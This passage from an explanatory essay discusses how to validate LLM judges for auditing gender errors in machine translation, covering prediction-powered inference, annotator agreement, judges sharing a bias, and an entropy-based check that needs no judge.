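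*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states two of PPI's assumptions. The labeled and unlabeled texts must come from the same distribution, and the model making the predictions must be independent of the data. An auditor who adjusts the prompt until the judge matches the human labels therefore needs new human labels for the audit.

The first assumption rules out reusing labels from an older, worse system. Suppose that system was wrong in 30% of sentences about women, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The judge would have flagged 19.4%, or 10.6 points too few. Adding those 10.6 points to the 10.7% flagged for the new system gives 21.3% instead of the true 15%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give 15%, because it allows the true error rate to change as long as those two rates stay the same. PPI is therefore better when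 people can label a random sample of the audited translations, and the sensitivity and specificity formula is better when the labels come from elsewhere and both rates are known to be stable.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Both methods estimate the error rate that human annotators would have found, which may differ from the true rate. If annotators overlooked 10% of the errors in translations about women and none in those about men, even a perfect correction would give an error rate of 13.5% for women when the true rate was 15%.

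People often disagree about where the errors in a translation are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared professional annotators with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. On long web texts in 70 language pairs, two human annotators agreed on where the errors were with an F1 of only 0.36, even though marked passages counted as matching if they shared a single character. Agreement between models and people was lower, at 0.23 to 0.33. On two WMT datasets, human agreement was higher but still only 0.51 and 0.45.

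These figures cover all translation errors, so they don't measure how well people recognize gender. But they show that ordinary MQM annotations are a poor standard for a gender audit. This study's error list has no category for gender, so annotators would probably label a wrong gender as a mistranslation or grammar error, where human agreement in the 70 language pairs was only 0.29 and 0.10, respectively.

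Agreement is much higher when annotators answer a narrower question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had professional translators translate 100 WinoMT sentences with the key noun in both genders, then mark each version as correct or incorrect in context. The four translators, one per target language, matched the dataset's labels with a kappa of about 0.93. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary text, because the WinoMT sentences are short and follow templates. An audit should still ask annotators specifically about gender.

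Annotators also need rules for difficult cases. *ConGA*, the manual annotation scheme for English–Italian translation, provides a detailed set:

- In English, annotators tag each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. In Italian, they tag only words that show gender, so *reattive* ("reactive") gets a feminine tag but *sensibili* ("sensitive") gets none.
- Numbers link the tags to individual people, so annotators can follow each person from the English to the Italian.
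- A masculine form counts as masculine even where Italian convention treats it as a general default.
- Names don't normally reveal gender, but the full name of a well-known public figure does.

Some of these rules are choices about what to measure. The last one is an example, and it resembles GATE's rule on names. An audit must settle these definitions before labeling starts and give the same ones to the judge, or it will count differences in definition as judge errors.

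*ConGA* also separates wrong genders from those the source doesn't justify. When the English was ambiguous and TowerInstruct 7B chose a gender, it chose the masculine for 215 people and the feminine for 35. When the English stated the gender and the Italian expressed one, the model was wrong for 8 of 112 women and none of 173 men. An audit that reported only the second result would miss most of the masculine default. However, one trained linguist labeled the whole dataset, and the paper does not report agreement with a second annotator.

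High agreement with human labels can still be weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a fairness benchmark unrelated to translation, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 98.8% of 720 human labels. The paper reports the judge's mistakes separately for each label, as an audit should. But one author, who knew the study's hypotheses, supplied all the human labels. The smallest category also had only 73 cases, so although the judge made no mistakes on them, its error rate there could still be about 4%. At least two annotators who don't know the judge's answers should label each translation, and the audit should report their agreement separately for women and men.

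### The case for and against learned judges

The best argument for learned judges is scale. A judge can label every translation in dozens of languages, including rare occupations and long texts that a small human sample would miss. It can also apply the same instructions to every system, whereas human annotators change between projects and get tired.

In some settings, a judge's scores may reveal problems in the human labels. In 25 pairs of the 70-language-pair test, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on overall scores significantly better than people agreed with each other, and in 7 it agreed significantly worse. Most of the 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was especially low. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that one of the rounds probably had problems, and suggest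 using models to find such cases.

Learned judges may share the fault they are supposed to detect, which is the main argument against using them. A judge that scores masculine forms higher may fail to detect when a system uses them wrongly, and adding more judges doesn't help if they all have the same bias.

Almaghout and colleagues found a clear case of such a shared error. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators consistently scored these zero, but the four language models gave them high scores, even though the prompt told them to give zero for the wrong variety. The models come from different developers, yet all favored the variety more common in training data. Masculine forms are also more common there than feminine ones, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that a gender label is right.

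A judge may also save less human work than its accuracy suggests. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairs of models in which one answered questions and the other judged the answers. They compared having people label the answers directly with using human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro and for none on the image-and-text benchmark MMMU-Pro.

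An accurate judge does not always reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's exam answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of the answers were correct, so a judge could seem accurate by accepting nearly all of them. Gender audits face the same problem when a translation system makes few errors. Labeling gender is probably easier than checking exam answers, so judges may save more labels in gender audits, but an auditor can find out only by measuring how often the judge misses gender errors and how often it flags correct translations.

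### Which uses does the evidence support?

An audit can reasonably use a learned judge to label gender if it validates the judge for each gender and language. It should report the number of human labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the error rates before and after correction, also with confidence intervals. If J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is low for any group, the audit should make a weaker claim or rely on human labels.

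**Comparing masculine and feminine versions within one language** is also a reasonable use, because a judge's general leniency in that language affects both versions. The comparison shows which form the judge scores higher. It measures the translation system only if the system wrote both versions and the auditor has already ruled out a bias in the judge toward either form.

Comparing raw quality scores for texts about women and men cannot prove that a system is fair. In the first example, the system's gender error rate is 15% for women and 10% for men, and the judge catches 60% of the errors for women and 90% of those for men. If the judge deducts 5 points for every error it catches, the average deduction is 0.45 points for both groups (0.15 × 0.60 × 5 for women and 0.10 × 0.90 × 5 for men), although the system makes 50% more errors for women. Raw scores are even less suitable for comparing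 languages because judges use different standards in different languages.

### A check that needs no judge

An auditor can also test whether a system varies its translations when the source leaves gender open. Staliūnaitė and colleagues draw 128 random translations of each source from the system and measure their entropy, which is low when the translations are alike and high when they differ. An embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are. The researchers then compare an explicit source, such as one where a mechanic is "she", with the same sentence using "they":

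ΔH = (entropy for explicit source − entropy for ambiguous source) / average of the two

ΔH should be negative, because the system should vary more when the source is ambiguous. The table gives values calculated from the published average entropies for WinoMT, because some of the printed ΔH figures are differences that were not divided by the average.

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
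|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | +0.09 | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| M2M100 | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Tower+ 9B | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

Only Tower+ 9B, a translation model based on a language model, varied more for ambiguous sources than for unambiguous ones in all four languages. OPUS-MT and M2M100, two older translation models, varied less for ambiguous sources in Spanish and French.

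A related measure tests whether the system assigns a higher probability to the correct gender than to the wrong one when the source makes gender explicit. Across 16 combinations of system and language on WinoMT, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with ordinary gender accuracy (negative is the desired direction). On mGeNTE, the correlation was −0.40 and not statistically significant. The mGeNTE test is harder to interpret because its "incorrect" translations are gender-neutral rather than wrongly gendered.

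Entropy also reflects differences unrelated to gender. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", OPUS-MT used only masculine forms for the mechanic in both Spanish and French. The entropy was 0.74 in Spanish and 0.00 in French, so other wording must have caused the Spanish variation. Entropy also doesn't show which gender a system uses more often, since a system that always used the feminine would also have low entropy.

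The method doesn't use a judge's quality ratings, but it still depends on a learned model. If the embedding model represents *mecánico* and *mecánica* almost identically, the entropy won't reflect a real mix of genders. An auditor can check this by having people count the masculine and feminine forms in a sample of the translations.
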